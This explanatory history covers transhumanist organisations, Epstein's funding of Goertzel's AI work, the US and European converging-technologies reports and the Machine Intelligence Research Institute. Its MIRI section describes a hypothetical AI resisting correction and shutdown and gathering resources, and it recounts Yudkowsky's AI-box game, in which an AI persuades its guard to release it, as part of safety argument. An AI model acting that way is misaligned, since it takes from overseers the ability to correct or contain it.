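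Wikipedia's *Humanity+* cites a 2006 report by the journalist William Saletan that left-wing and libertarian members had been struggling for control since 2004. According to Hughes, the libertarians won in 2009. He has written that libertarians and singularitarians, who put their hopes in a coming singularity, campaigned to take over the board and pushed out the left. He named Patri Friedman, who led a project to build self-governing cities at sea, as one of the allies they brought in. He said this camp went on to dominate the wider transhumanist community, backed by the philanthropy of Peter Thiel, a technology investor who funded both Friedman's project and Yudkowsky's institute.

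Hughes was a party to the quarrel, and the record of the vote supports only part of his account. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists five winners of two-year seats: Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Todd Huffman and Mike LaTorra. It lists Friedman separately, as one of three directors serving for 2009 only, so he may not have won his seat in that vote. Goertzel's election does not fit easily with a libertarian takeover, since he had criticised the extropians in 2000 for neglecting people who could not keep up. The Mormon association's voting members could also take part, which suggests the election was fairly open.

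The claim about Thiel is harder to test because Hughes names gifts to other organisations but none to Humanity+. Thiel's money could still have influenced the movement's direction by giving the singularitarians salaries, conferences and publicity that the left did not have, but that isn't evidence that he paid for an election. *The Techno-centred Imagination* (MacFarlane, 2018), a sociology thesis based on two years of fieldwork, also mentions bitter divisions among transhumanists, but draws on Hughes to explain them.

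If the libertarians did prevail, they prevailed more among leaders and donors than among ordinary transhumanists. In the Terasem survey, three years after the election, the left still outnumbered libertarians.

Political divisions also did not match divisions over the singularity as neatly as Hughes's account implies. His *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013) reported a survey of the IEET's own audience in which 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, against 45% of everyone else. He suggested that revolutionaries had long been attracted to the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order.

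In the same article Hughes distinguished technoprogressives from the Friendly AI camp. Technoprogressives, he wrote, accepted that AI might advance quickly and that people should prepare for it, but they thought its effects were much more likely to build up gradually than to come in a sudden leap, and so would be more open to democratic control. Hughes dismissed as "hand-waving" the idea that only a friendly, godlike AI could protect people from a hostile one, and wanted to work through existing disputes over cyber-warfare and the regulation of technology. But he was unsure how far to go, and asked whether his side would support international police action against unsafe AI, which he compared to the attempts to control weapons of mass destruction that had led to the invasion of Iraq.

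The IEET's social make-up remained close to that of the rest of the movement. According to the IEET, the technoprogressives in the 2013 survey were 91% male and 91% white, and half had a master's, doctoral or professional degree. By 2017 they had moved somewhat further left, according to the institute's *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (2017).

### Jeffrey Epstein's payments

Goertzel later became chairman of Humanity+. Its best-documented outside money came through him from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who had gone to jail in Florida in 2008 for a sex offence. The New York Times reported some of this funding before the US Justice Department released its files on Epstein. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, quotes the newspaper as saying that an Epstein charity gave the association $20,000 in 2011 and that his foundation gave $100,000 to pay Goertzel's salary.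 LittleSis lists both sums under 2011, but the $100,000 was probably a grant that Goertzel dates to 2001, for a research fellowship at the University of New Mexico.

The later money was for OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AI project. Mycroft's South China Morning Post article, *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, drew on nearly 800 pages of the files released in 2026 and found that Epstein had provided at least $113,000 for the project between 2010 and 2015. According to *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants*, Yeni Şafak's summary of that investigation, the money went to Humanity+, which passed it to Novamente, a company that Goertzel owned. Novamente could then act as the "industry sponsor" that the Hong Kong government required before it would fund university research.

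Under one such grant, according to a project description in the *Epstein Files*, the government paid 90% of the project's cost and Novamente paid 10%, or about $40,000. Humanity+ donated the first $20,000 of Novamente's share, using money from Epstein's foundation. Because the government paid nine dollars for each dollar from the sponsor, a modest sum from Epstein helped Goertzel secure at least HK$8.9 million (about $1.14 million). The money may have gone through Humanity+ because US foundations can give to a charity much more easily than to a private company.

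Goertzel handled at least some of the arrangements himself. In a January 2014 email, reproduced in Epstein Exposed's *EFTA02677598*, he asked Epstein to send $45,000 that he owed to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, and referred to the money's "brief residence" in the Humanity+ bank account.

In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel replied that he had received about $360,000 from Epstein in all, had known nothing of the crimes and deeply regretted the relationship. He wrote that hardly anyone would fund AGI research at the time and that he had approached hundreds of possible donors. When Epstein went to jail in 2008, Goertzel believed his story that political enemies had framed him, and did not look into it. He was reassured that eminent scientists such as Marvin Minsky still accepted Epstein. Mycroft reports that there is no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

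In his reply, Goertzel writes that about $100,000 of the total came after Epstein's 2008 sentence and the rest before, but his own list of payments shows $100,000 in 2001 and about $260,000 from 2009 to 2016. According to the list, $10,000 in 2011 and $30,000 in 2013 came through Humanity+. The 2011 figure is half of what the New York Times reported for that year, and the list does not link the $45,000 payment of 2014 to Humanity+. Goertzel says he reconstructed the figures mostly from the released emails and might have some details slightly wrong.

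Goertzel also acknowledges writing to Epstein that the events behind the later allegations were surely between "reasonably mature people who mutually consented". Mycroft dates the remark to 2015, when Goertzel was seeking another $25,000. Epstein had been convicted seven years earlier, so the ignorance Goertzel describes came partly from his decision not to check.

### Income and present work

Tax filings give a fair picture of the organisation's finances since 2016. ProPublica's *Humanity Plus Inc* has figures for these years, each ending in June:

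| Year to June | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $297,491 | $196,237 |
| 2018 | $217,255 | $294,102 |
| 2019 | $435,114 | $444,272 |
| 2020 | $93,703 | $125,478 |
| 2021 | $27,492 | $61,194 |
| 2023 | $292,831 | $292,164 |
| 2024 | $35,907 | $48,433 |
| 2025 | $263,171 | $268,773 |

ProPublica has no figures for 2011 to 2016, so the filings there do not show how much of Epstein's money passed through the accounts or what share of income it made up.

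Income varied more than tenfold over these years, and in the high-income years nearly all of it came from donations. In 2023 and 2025 Humanity+ spent almost exactly what it took in. It looks like a small charity that occasionally receives a large gift for a particular project and spends it at once, rather than a membership body that lives on dues. It spent very little on salaries. Natasha Vita-More, the Extropy Institute's last president, ran Humanity+ for years and received no more than $16,500 in any year for which figures are available.

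According to Cause IQ's *Humanity Plus*, Humanity+ has recently helped sponsor a longevity conference in South Africa, supported two educational projects in Ethiopia, Anyone Can Code and DigiTruck, and run online events under the name H+ Academy. Vita-More is now president and Goertzel is chairman. The organisation has no employees, all eight directors and officers are unpaid, and it had $12,943 left in June 2025.

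## The US government's Converging Technologies programme and the bioethics dispute

In December 2001, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on how new technologies could improve human performance. The World Transhumanist Association, which had similar interests, had only just begun to organise itself. The agencies' report appeared in the summer of 2002 and brought human enhancement into official science policy. By the summer of 2004, an American bioethics council and a group of experts advising the European Commission had both argued for more restraint.

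### The workshop and its report

Mihail Roco, the NSF's senior adviser for nanotechnology, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the foundation, edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. It covered four fields, known together as NBIC: nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. One contributor wrote that cognitive scientists would think of something new, nanotechnologists would build it, biotechnologists would implement it, and computer specialists would monitor and control it.

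The case for joining the fields was that each provides tools for the others. *Converging Technologies*, the later European report (Nordmann, 2004), gives examples. Nanotechnology supplies biotechnology with better probes and sensors. Biotechnology offers nanotechnologists the mechanisms cells use to recognise and transport molecules, and information technology provides the computing power to model complex processes in both.

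The participants came from government, universities and private industry, according to CNET, and their themes ranged from human cognition to health and national security. Former House Speaker Newt Gingrich was among the contributors. Some of the proposals resembled those in *Extropy*. The report predicted direct connections between brains and machines that would change factory work, control cars and "ensure military superiority". It also described a new sense that would let a person "gulp" down a book and reason with its contents at once. It suggested that "wholly new ethical principles" might one day govern brain implants and the place of robots in society.

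Roco and Bainbridge wanted the government to make this work a national research priority, and thought the century could end in "world peace, universal prosperity". CNET reported doubts about whether anyone would or should follow the recommendations.

### Bainbridge and the agencies

Bainbridge had links to the transhumanist movement, but the clearest ones date from after the workshop. In 2005 he published the essay "The Transhuman Heresy" in the Journal of Evolution and Technology, which the World Transhumanist Association had started. He also became a senior fellow of Bostrom and Hughes's think tank, the IEET. Hughes wrote a chapter on the politics of human enhancement for a later NBIC volume that Bainbridge and Roco edited.

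These links show that Bainbridge shared the movement's interests and helped one of its leaders reach an audience of officials and scientists. They don't show that a transhumanist body prompted the workshop, since the IEET did not yet exist. At least one extropian seems to have heard of the report only once it was public. In *ConvergingTechnologies*, a message to the extropian list on 11 July 2002, Davis (2002) linked to the report, asked whether anyone else had seen it, and said he had read only the titles.

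Parts of the government already wanted much of what the report proposed. A chapter of the report by Michael Goldblatt of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described the agency's existing programmes for enhancing human performance. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Institute for Soldier Nanotechnology opened in March 2002, three months before the date on the report. Its 44 professors worked towards a light battle suit that would stop bullets and make the wearer stronger. Nordmann cites the institute as an example of research within the American programme, but the dates suggest that it would have existed without the report.

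Bainbridge probably had more effect on the report's scope and tone than on the demand for the research. A defence agency may want stronger and more alert soldiers without caring about humanity's next stage of evolution. The report combined both aims, and Bainbridge was the editor with a known interest in that evolution. But the report had many contributors, so he can't be given sole credit for its more visionary passages.

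### The President's Council on Bioethics

The President's Council on Bioethics, also American, was the first official body to set out a full case against this outlook. President George W. Bush had created it to advise him, with the physician and philosopher Leon Kass as chairman. Its *Beyond Therapy* (2003) quoted the NSF report's hope of "a golden age" as an example of scientists prophesying a better-than-human world. *Beyond Therapy* probably did not begin as a reply to the NSF report, however. Kass told Bush in his covering letter of October 2003 that the work had taken more than sixteen months, so the members had started by mid-June 2002.

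The Council considered only what people might freely choose for themselves or their children, and left aside bioterrorism and control by governments. It began with the wishes for better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. It accepted the usual worries about safety, fairness, unequal access and social pressure, but did not think they went deep enough. Some people feared that enhancement was dehumanising, yet complained that the poor would not get it. The Council compared them to diners who say, "The food is contaminated, but why are my portions so small?"

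The President's Council on Bioethics then gave four deeper reasons for concern:

- **Humility.** A doctor who treats disease is guided by the patient's natural health. Someone who redesigns a healthy body has no such standard and follows only his own will.
- **The dignity of human activity.** People who learn courage by facing frightening things can see how their efforts changed them. A drug that removes fear works on a passive person and does not produce courage.
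- **Identity.** An achievement that comes from an outside intervention belongs less fully to the person. The Council asked whether someone with a physics textbook on a brain chip would really know physics.
- **Flourishing.** A person might get a narrow version of what he wanted, such as happy feelings without the love or accomplishment that normally give rise to them.

The Council's members qualified nearly all of this. They noted that nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria, so respect for what nature gives is not enough to decide what to leave alone. The argument also requires that something in human nature in particular be good and worth keeping, such as the human life cycle or the way parents have children, and transhumanists reject that premise. The Council also accepted that a drug to steady a surgeon's hand would not be cheating, because the drug is not the source of the surgeon's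 skill.

The Council also argued that thirty more years of healthy life might be good for each person who chose them but could leave everyone worse off if most people did. The members compared this to a tragedy of the commons, in which many people's reasonable use of a shared resource ruins it. This argument does not depend on a theory of human nature. A transhumanist can accept that this risk exists and still prefer to deal with the social problems, for instance through pensions or taxes, rather than give up the extra years.

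*Beyond Therapy* had little direct effect on enhancement research because it did not ask for any new law. The political scientist Schaub pointed out in *Methuselah and Us* that it offered no policy prescriptions, unlike the Council's first report. The Council's members wrote that they were not condemning biotechnology, but the extropians still held their Vital Progress Summit in response to the report.

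### The European answer

The European Commission's research staff reported on two American NBIC conferences in a June 2003 newsletter. That December the Commission set up a group of 25 experts, chaired by Kristine Bruland, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur. The group met four times and delivered its report in July 2004. The experts noted that early responses to the American initiative had raised alarm about "transhumanist ambitions" to turn humans into machines.

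The group's main argument was that converging technologies could serve almost any goal. Nordmann defines them as technologies and bodies of knowledge that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". A Canadian government study had chosen health, food and the environment, and a Norwegian researcher had proposed salmon farming. If the group was right, the American organisers had chosen human enhancement as a goal, and it did not follow from the technologies themselves. The Europeans wanted scientists, social scientists and the public to choose goals together, and suggested natural language processing and the treatment of obesity as examples.

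The group also distinguished engineering *of* the mind and body, such as brain implants, from engineering *for* them, such as tools that present information more clearly or help people monitor their own health. It preferred the second but admitted that the difference was not absolute, since a tool can also change how people think. Either approach could lead people to give up freedom and responsibility to machines.

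The experts were sceptical about demand for enhancement as well. They imagined brain implants going on sale. Five per cent never work, and another five per cent stop working within three months. Half of the remaining users have to stop what they are doing to consult the implant, so only 45% of buyers get what they hoped for. A few users suffer brain damage. Another company already sells a voice-controlled wristband that does the same things, and the implants fail commercially. The story is invented, so it is not evidence about real implants, but it gives reasons to doubt the common assumption that everyone will want an enhancement once it is available.

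A real project to build an artificial hand that patients would control through nerve signals prompted an argument about how medicine is funded. A company that wants to sell the hand at a profit needs more customers than disabled people alone can provide, so it has a reason to look for military, entertainment and enhancement uses. A public health service can pay for it as a costly, individually fitted treatment and does not need the other markets. On this view, the way a country pays for medicine affects how long it can keep therapy separate from enhancement.

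The group's recommendation to keep European research strictly separate from military ambitions was the furthest of its 16 from American practice. National feeling may have contributed to such differences. A speaker at the London launch, writing in Soft Machines' *Converging technologies in Europe and the USA*, was struck by how much the discussion was about Europe setting itself apart from the United States.

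The Commission launched a public debate on the report at a Brussels conference in September 2004, which Coenen, Rader and Fleischer describe in *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on a later research project, people came to see the group's concept as the official European approach. The concept also inspired further studies, but some of the Commission staff who shaped policy had ideas largely unconnected with it. In 2006 the European Parliament commissioned its own study, *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies* by Berloznik, Casert and colleagues, from a group of five technology assessment bodies.

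### "The world's most dangerous idea"

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would pose the greatest threat to humanity if people embraced it. Francis Fukuyama, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University and a member of Kass's council, chose transhumanism.

Fukuyama's main concern was equality. According to Agar (2007), in *Whereto Transhumanism*, Fukuyama thinks every human being has a genetic endowment that makes them human "in essence". If equal rights depend on this shared essence, changing it puts those rights at risk. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) asked what rights enhanced people would claim compared with "those left behind", and whether anyone could hold back once some had moved ahead. He thought the danger was greatest for people in poor countries, who would probably not get the technology at all. He ended by comparing the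 issue to environmentalism, which had taught people humility towards the rest of nature. He warned that without a similar humility about human nature, transhumanists might deface humanity with "genetic bulldozers and psychotropic shopping malls".

Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, replied that a human essence can be the basis of moral worth only if it means something broad, such as the capacity for moral agency. He argued that the enhancements transhumanists want, including longer healthy lives, better memory and more control over emotions, would not take that capacity away, so enhanced and ordinary people would still have the same claim to equal rights.

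This answers the claim about essence well but the political worry less well, because people can deserve equal rights and still lose them to a stronger group. Even without a theory of genes, Fukuyama could fear that a cleverer, longer-lived elite would demand privileges and be able to get them. The World Transhumanist Association addresses this fear more directly when it suggests taxes and publicly funded enhancement, though that relies on the elite agreeing to pay. The Council warned of a biologically improved "aristocracy", but also pointed out that refrigerators and antibiotics had eventually reached the poor.

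Transhumanists called Kass, Fukuyama and others who opposed changing human nature "bioconservatives". Agar thought these critics were more likely than transhumanists to argue from caricatures of the technology. That is hard to reconcile with *Beyond Therapy*, which said that genetically engineered "designer babies" were not likely soon.

The two sides disagree most sharply about children. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* says that transhumanists want parents to normally have the right to choose enhancements for their future children. Unlike an adult who takes a drug to improve his memory, a child whose parents chose her genes has not made the decision herself, and the Council feared that such choices would add to the power parents already have over their children.

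### Funding and later official interest

Roco and Bainbridge did not get the large national programme they had asked for, and it is hard to tell how much smaller projects owed to their report. Nordmann's group found it extremely difficult to get funding figures for converging technologies, even compared with nanotechnology, where funding already overlapped with ordinary chemistry and physics. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of December 2003 required officials to consider ethical concerns about nanotechnology, including its use in "enhancing human intelligence" and in creating AI that exceeds human capacity, but did not set these uses as goals.

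For the doctoral dissertation *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, at York University in Toronto, Jeffrey (2025) asked transhumanists about the expectations behind their visions and studied how those visions affect decisions to invest money and effort. Jeffrey then interviewed engineers, scientists and innovators to explore whether transhumanist ideas affect the technology that people are building now. The analysis used grounded theory, a method in which the researcher develops an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand.

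Jeffrey argues that visions of the future have real effects because people invest in making them happen. The dissertation also finds that transhumanism's flexibility brings together people with different aims but makes the movement fragment. Interviews are a good way to learn how people explain their decisions, but weaker evidence of where money would otherwise have gone. The label is also a difficulty because many people with transhumanist views, including Ray Kurzweil, do not call themselves transhumanists, as Thomas notes in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*.

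The NSF kept using the word "convergence", but no longer tied it specifically to enhancement. In 2016 it named convergence research, meaning research that combines disciplines to solve difficult problems, as one of its ten "big ideas". Since then, official interest in enhancement has been clearest among armed forces. In 2021 Britain's Ministry of Defence, working with the German military, published a study of human augmentation. In April 2024 NATO published a summary of its strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement, which includes principles for responsible use.

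## The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a charity in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Within three years Yudkowsky had decided that the hard part was making it friendly, and from 2013 the institute concentrated on the mathematics of that problem. Since 2024 its main aim has been to persuade governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

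### The plan to build a superintelligence

Yudkowsky was 20 when the institute opened in July 2000. The Atkinses paid for its founding, according to LittleSis, but no published source gives the amount. MIRI's own history gives the original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", while the tax forms quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* give it as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Both may be right, because the goal could have changed before the institute filed those forms. The earliest filing listed in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* is for 2001, and by the middle of that year Yudkowsky had published a long document called *Creating Friendly AI*.

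Yudkowsky at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In 2003 the institute dropped Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI.

The institute kept the idea of building AI. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, a project for which he later took money from Jeffrey Epstein. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog. The mission statement in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, still allows it to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" if necessary.

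In these years the institute was close to organised transhumanism. It sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005.

### The Friendly AI argument

Yudkowsky thought of intelligence as the ability to find actions that bring about a chosen result, whatever it is. If a programmer reverses the score a chess program gives each position, the program will be just as good at finding losing moves as it was at finding winning ones. In the same way, a very capable AI could have almost any goal, and it might learn everything about what people want and still have no reason to provide it.

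Most of these possible goals would be bad for people. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a paper from the institute, uses thought experiments and psychological research to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. An AI told to minimise human suffering could do so by killing everyone painlessly. If its programmers forbade killing, it might keep everyone unconscious instead, so they would have to foresee that too. A weak system would never find or carry out such plans, but gaps in its instructions become more dangerous as it improves, because it can consider far more plans.

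An AI with the wrong goal would also have a reason to resist correction. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it can predict that there will be fewer paperclips if people change that goal, so it would try to stop them. It would resist a shutdown for the same reason, and it would try to get money, computers and energy because these help with nearly any goal. It could do all this without fearing death or enjoying power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a similar case in a 2008 paper that the institute's supporters often recommended.

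Engineers normally make software safe by releasing it, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky thought this would fail with a superintelligence, which could hide a fault in its goals until nobody could stop it. If AI improved itself as quickly as I. J. Good had suggested, people might have very little time to notice the fault. He concluded that the goals had to be right before anyone switched the system on.

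To test whether people could instead keep the AI on an isolated computer, Yudkowsky devised a game in which he played the AI and tried, by typing, to persuade another person to let him out. He won the first three games, in 2002 and 2005, and has written that he lost two later ones. The players kept their conversations secret, and the people he played against were volunteers rather than trained guards. The games show that some people who expect to refuse can change their minds, but not how well a carefully designed confinement system would work.

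In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI the goal of doing what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Muehlhauser and Helm also recommended theories of this kind. The programmers would have to define the process for working out these idealised wishes and decide what the AI should do if people still disagreed at the end, but they would not have to write out human values in full.

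### LessWrong and the search for recruits

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute was looking for "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. He ended up writing a long series of blog posts, known as the Sequences, on reasoning, morality, decision theory and AI. Many of them first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used the posts as the starting material for LessWrong.

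The institute called the new site "a key venue" for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows first heard of it there. From 2010 Yudkowsky published a serial, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry has been brought up on science. According to Timelines, several of the institute's larger donors first heard of the institute through this story.

LessWrong therefore had two purposes from the beginning. Readers could learn about common errors in reasoning without caring about AI, but the founder hoped that people who reasoned better would come to agree with him about AI. Readers' later agreement on AI risk is weaker evidence than it looks, because although the arguments persuaded some of them, others came to the site already finding those arguments plausible.

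### Holden Karnofsky's review

GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities where donations do the most good, had been hearing about the institute from its readers. In a June 2010 post, GiveWell (2010) saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained why on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it.

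Karnofsky began with the institute's own solution, an AI with goals that its builders believed to be Friendly. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. The proof could contain a mistake, the programmers could have misunderstood their own values, or the AI could have a false picture of the world. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results, and this plan could be tested only by carrying it out.

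Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. He argued that nearly all existing software either ran as a tool or could easily do so, and that a very powerful tool could help people solve the problem of Friendly AI. He also argued that the institute might be making a catastrophe more likely by working towards Friendly agents.

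He also doubted that AI would make a sudden jump. If specialised systems improved steadily, they could change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Programmers might also find that they could not make a system more intelligent without making it more helpful, since they often judged intelligence by helpfulness. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

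The rest of the review was about the organisation. Karnofsky wrote that the institute's staff believed themselves to be unusually rational but had achieved little that would show it, and that they spent most of their time on things other than AI. Its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, had never publicly endorsed its specific views. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to set their money aside until they found a better organisation.

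Luke Muehlhauser, who had gone from intern to executive director in seven months, agreed with much of what Karnofsky wrote about competence. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. In his longer answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he defended the mission and argued that the institute had done little research because it lacked the money and people for a research team, and had built a community of supporters to get them. He said two former employees had committed the theft, and a court had ordered them to repay the money.

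On the main question, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky replied that a powerful tool could be dangerous too, because people would follow plans they did not fully understand. They argued that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent. Agents would also be more useful, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might not be. Muehlhauser added that AI risk was worth working on even without a sudden jump, because machines would eventually do most tasks and would not automatically do what people liked.

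Muehlhauser was right about the incentives, since AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But developers have also been able to experiment, as Karnofsky predicted. They have released a long series of increasingly capable systems and learned from the faults of each, which the institute did not expect in 2012. It is still unclear whether this method will work with a system much more capable than the people testing it.

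The review seems to have helped the institute. The institute has published an outside accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015 and a full audit for each from 2016 to 2024, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

### Mathematical research and Open Philanthropy's grants

In January 2013 the institute took its present name, shortly after selling its conference, the Singularity Summit. That April Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. It had held the first of a series of workshops in November 2012. The new programme was still fairly informal. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he needed to describe the open problems in Friendly AI quickly, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft".

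One of these problems was how a system should reason about programs like itself. An AI that designs its own successor needs some assurance that the successor will keep its goals, but there are limits to what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Another was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes, which no real computer does. For example, a reasoner that has not calculated the trillionth digit of π can sensibly assign a 10% probability to that digit being 7, even though the answer is already fixed.

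The institute's best-known result, logical induction, deals with this second problem. It treats a reasoner's probability for a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if someone proves the statement and nothing if someone disproves it. The reasoner sets these prices each day. It is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from the prices while risking only a limited sum. Such a reasoner learns to recognise patterns in mathematics before it can prove them. The researchers proved that one exists, but the method they gave is far too slow for practical use.

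By then Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which began as a project of GiveWell and a foundation called Good Ventures. In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined five of the institute's recent results. Its four technical advisers included Paul Christiano, who had worked with the institute, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. It also commissioned reviews from seven professors and a graduate student, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

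Most of the reviewers thought the work was difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. The institute had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they did not have time to understand the work properly. If that is right, their verdict on its quality is weak evidence, but the advisers' doubt that the research would help if deep learning succeeded does not depend on how good the mathematics was.

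Open Philanthropy decided against giving the institute $1.5 million a year and instead gave it $500,000 for one year. It wanted to reward the institute for describing in detail, as early as 2001, the problem of giving AI the right goals, and to keep some variety in a small field. But it thought the institute's undiplomatic communication had made many AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

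The grants then grew quickly:

- **2017:** $3.75 million over three years. In Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the main reason given is a very positive review of logical induction by one outstanding machine learning researcher.
- **2019:** $2,652,500 over two years, as Good Ventures reported.
- **2020:** $7,703,750 over two years. Open Philanthropy took the amount from the combined judgements of a committee on support for effective altruism.

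These grants only partly reversed Karnofsky's verdict. He had changed his mind more about the organisation and the importance of AI risk than about the organisation's mathematical research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of that research and wrote only that it had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. That was higher than the tiny chance he had refused to fund in 2012, but it was still the same kind of bet on an unlikely success.

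### How the ideas reached computer scientists

LessWrong gave the institute's ideas a large audience among programmers. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on AGI at Google, as telling AI developers at a conference in Oxford that they "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". Tallinn already donated to the institute, so he had a reason to choose a flattering remark.

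Academic recognition had begun in December 2009, when the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, became the first edition to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. Students who had never visited LessWrong could now come across the idea in a university course.

Russell went further in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers. He argued against building machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people cannot state their objectives completely. He wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine would treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong, and so would allow it. This answers Yudkowsky's point about resistance, at least while the machine remains uncertain and treats the person's judgement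 as better than its own.

Russell's problem is very close to Yudkowsky's, but Russell also quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with the wrong purpose, so he could have found it without the institute. The evidence of the institute's influence is firmer on the narrower question of how to build an AI that lets people correct it. Researchers at the institute and Oxford called this property "corrigibility" in a paper for a 2015 workshop at a major AI conference. The unusual word is now common in AI safety, and Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley cited the paper in 2016 when they published a mathematical model of a robot with an off switch.

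The institute published fairly little through ordinary academic channels. One of the five results Open Philanthropy examined was a conference paper on how a proof-checking program can reason about itself. The paper's reviewer was impressed and thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

The institute also trained people who moved elsewhere. Evan Hubinger appears on its payroll from 2020 to 2022. He then went to Anthropic, where he became a leading alignment researcher. Open Philanthropy credited the institute with inspiring or helping other researchers, and this influence may have mattered more than its papers.

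### Income and donors

ProPublica has income and spending for every year from 2010 to 2024. Averaged over the main periods, they are as follows:

| Period | Income per year | Spending per year | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | $1.2 million | $1.0 million | Thiel, Tallinn and other donors; conference |
| 2013–2016 | $1.7 million | $1.3 million | Thiel until 2015; Open Philanthropy in 2016 |
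| 2017–2020 | $6.1 million | $4.9 million | Open Philanthropy; cryptocurrency investors |
| 2021 | $25.6 million | $6.8 million | Two cryptocurrency donors |
| 2022–2024 | $1.8 million | $6.2 million | Mostly savings |

Thiel first supported the institute in the winter of 2005–06, when he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. He joined its board of advisers in February 2006 and later invested in DeepMind. His foundation had given $1,627,000 in all by April 2026, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Open Philanthropy has given nearly ten times as much, $15.9 million, but Thiel's support mattered because it came when the institute was small. In 2020, MIRI expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60% of its budget for the next two years (MIRI 2020). Some of that money came from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

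The largest single gift came in 2021 from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that the institute sold the donated tokens for $15,592,829, which was 61% of its income of $25,558,423 that year. Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4,378,159, or 17%, bringing the two donors' combined share to nearly four fifths.

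The 61% overstates how much the institute depended on the donor in 2021, because the institute could spend no more than $2.5 million of the gift in each of the first four years. The gift mattered more from 2022 to 2024, when the institute spent $18.7 million and took in $5.3 million. In 2024 it received $595,907 in donations, slightly less than Yudkowsky's pay of $599,970. It ended that year with net assets of $15.2 million, enough for a little over two years at the same rate of spending.

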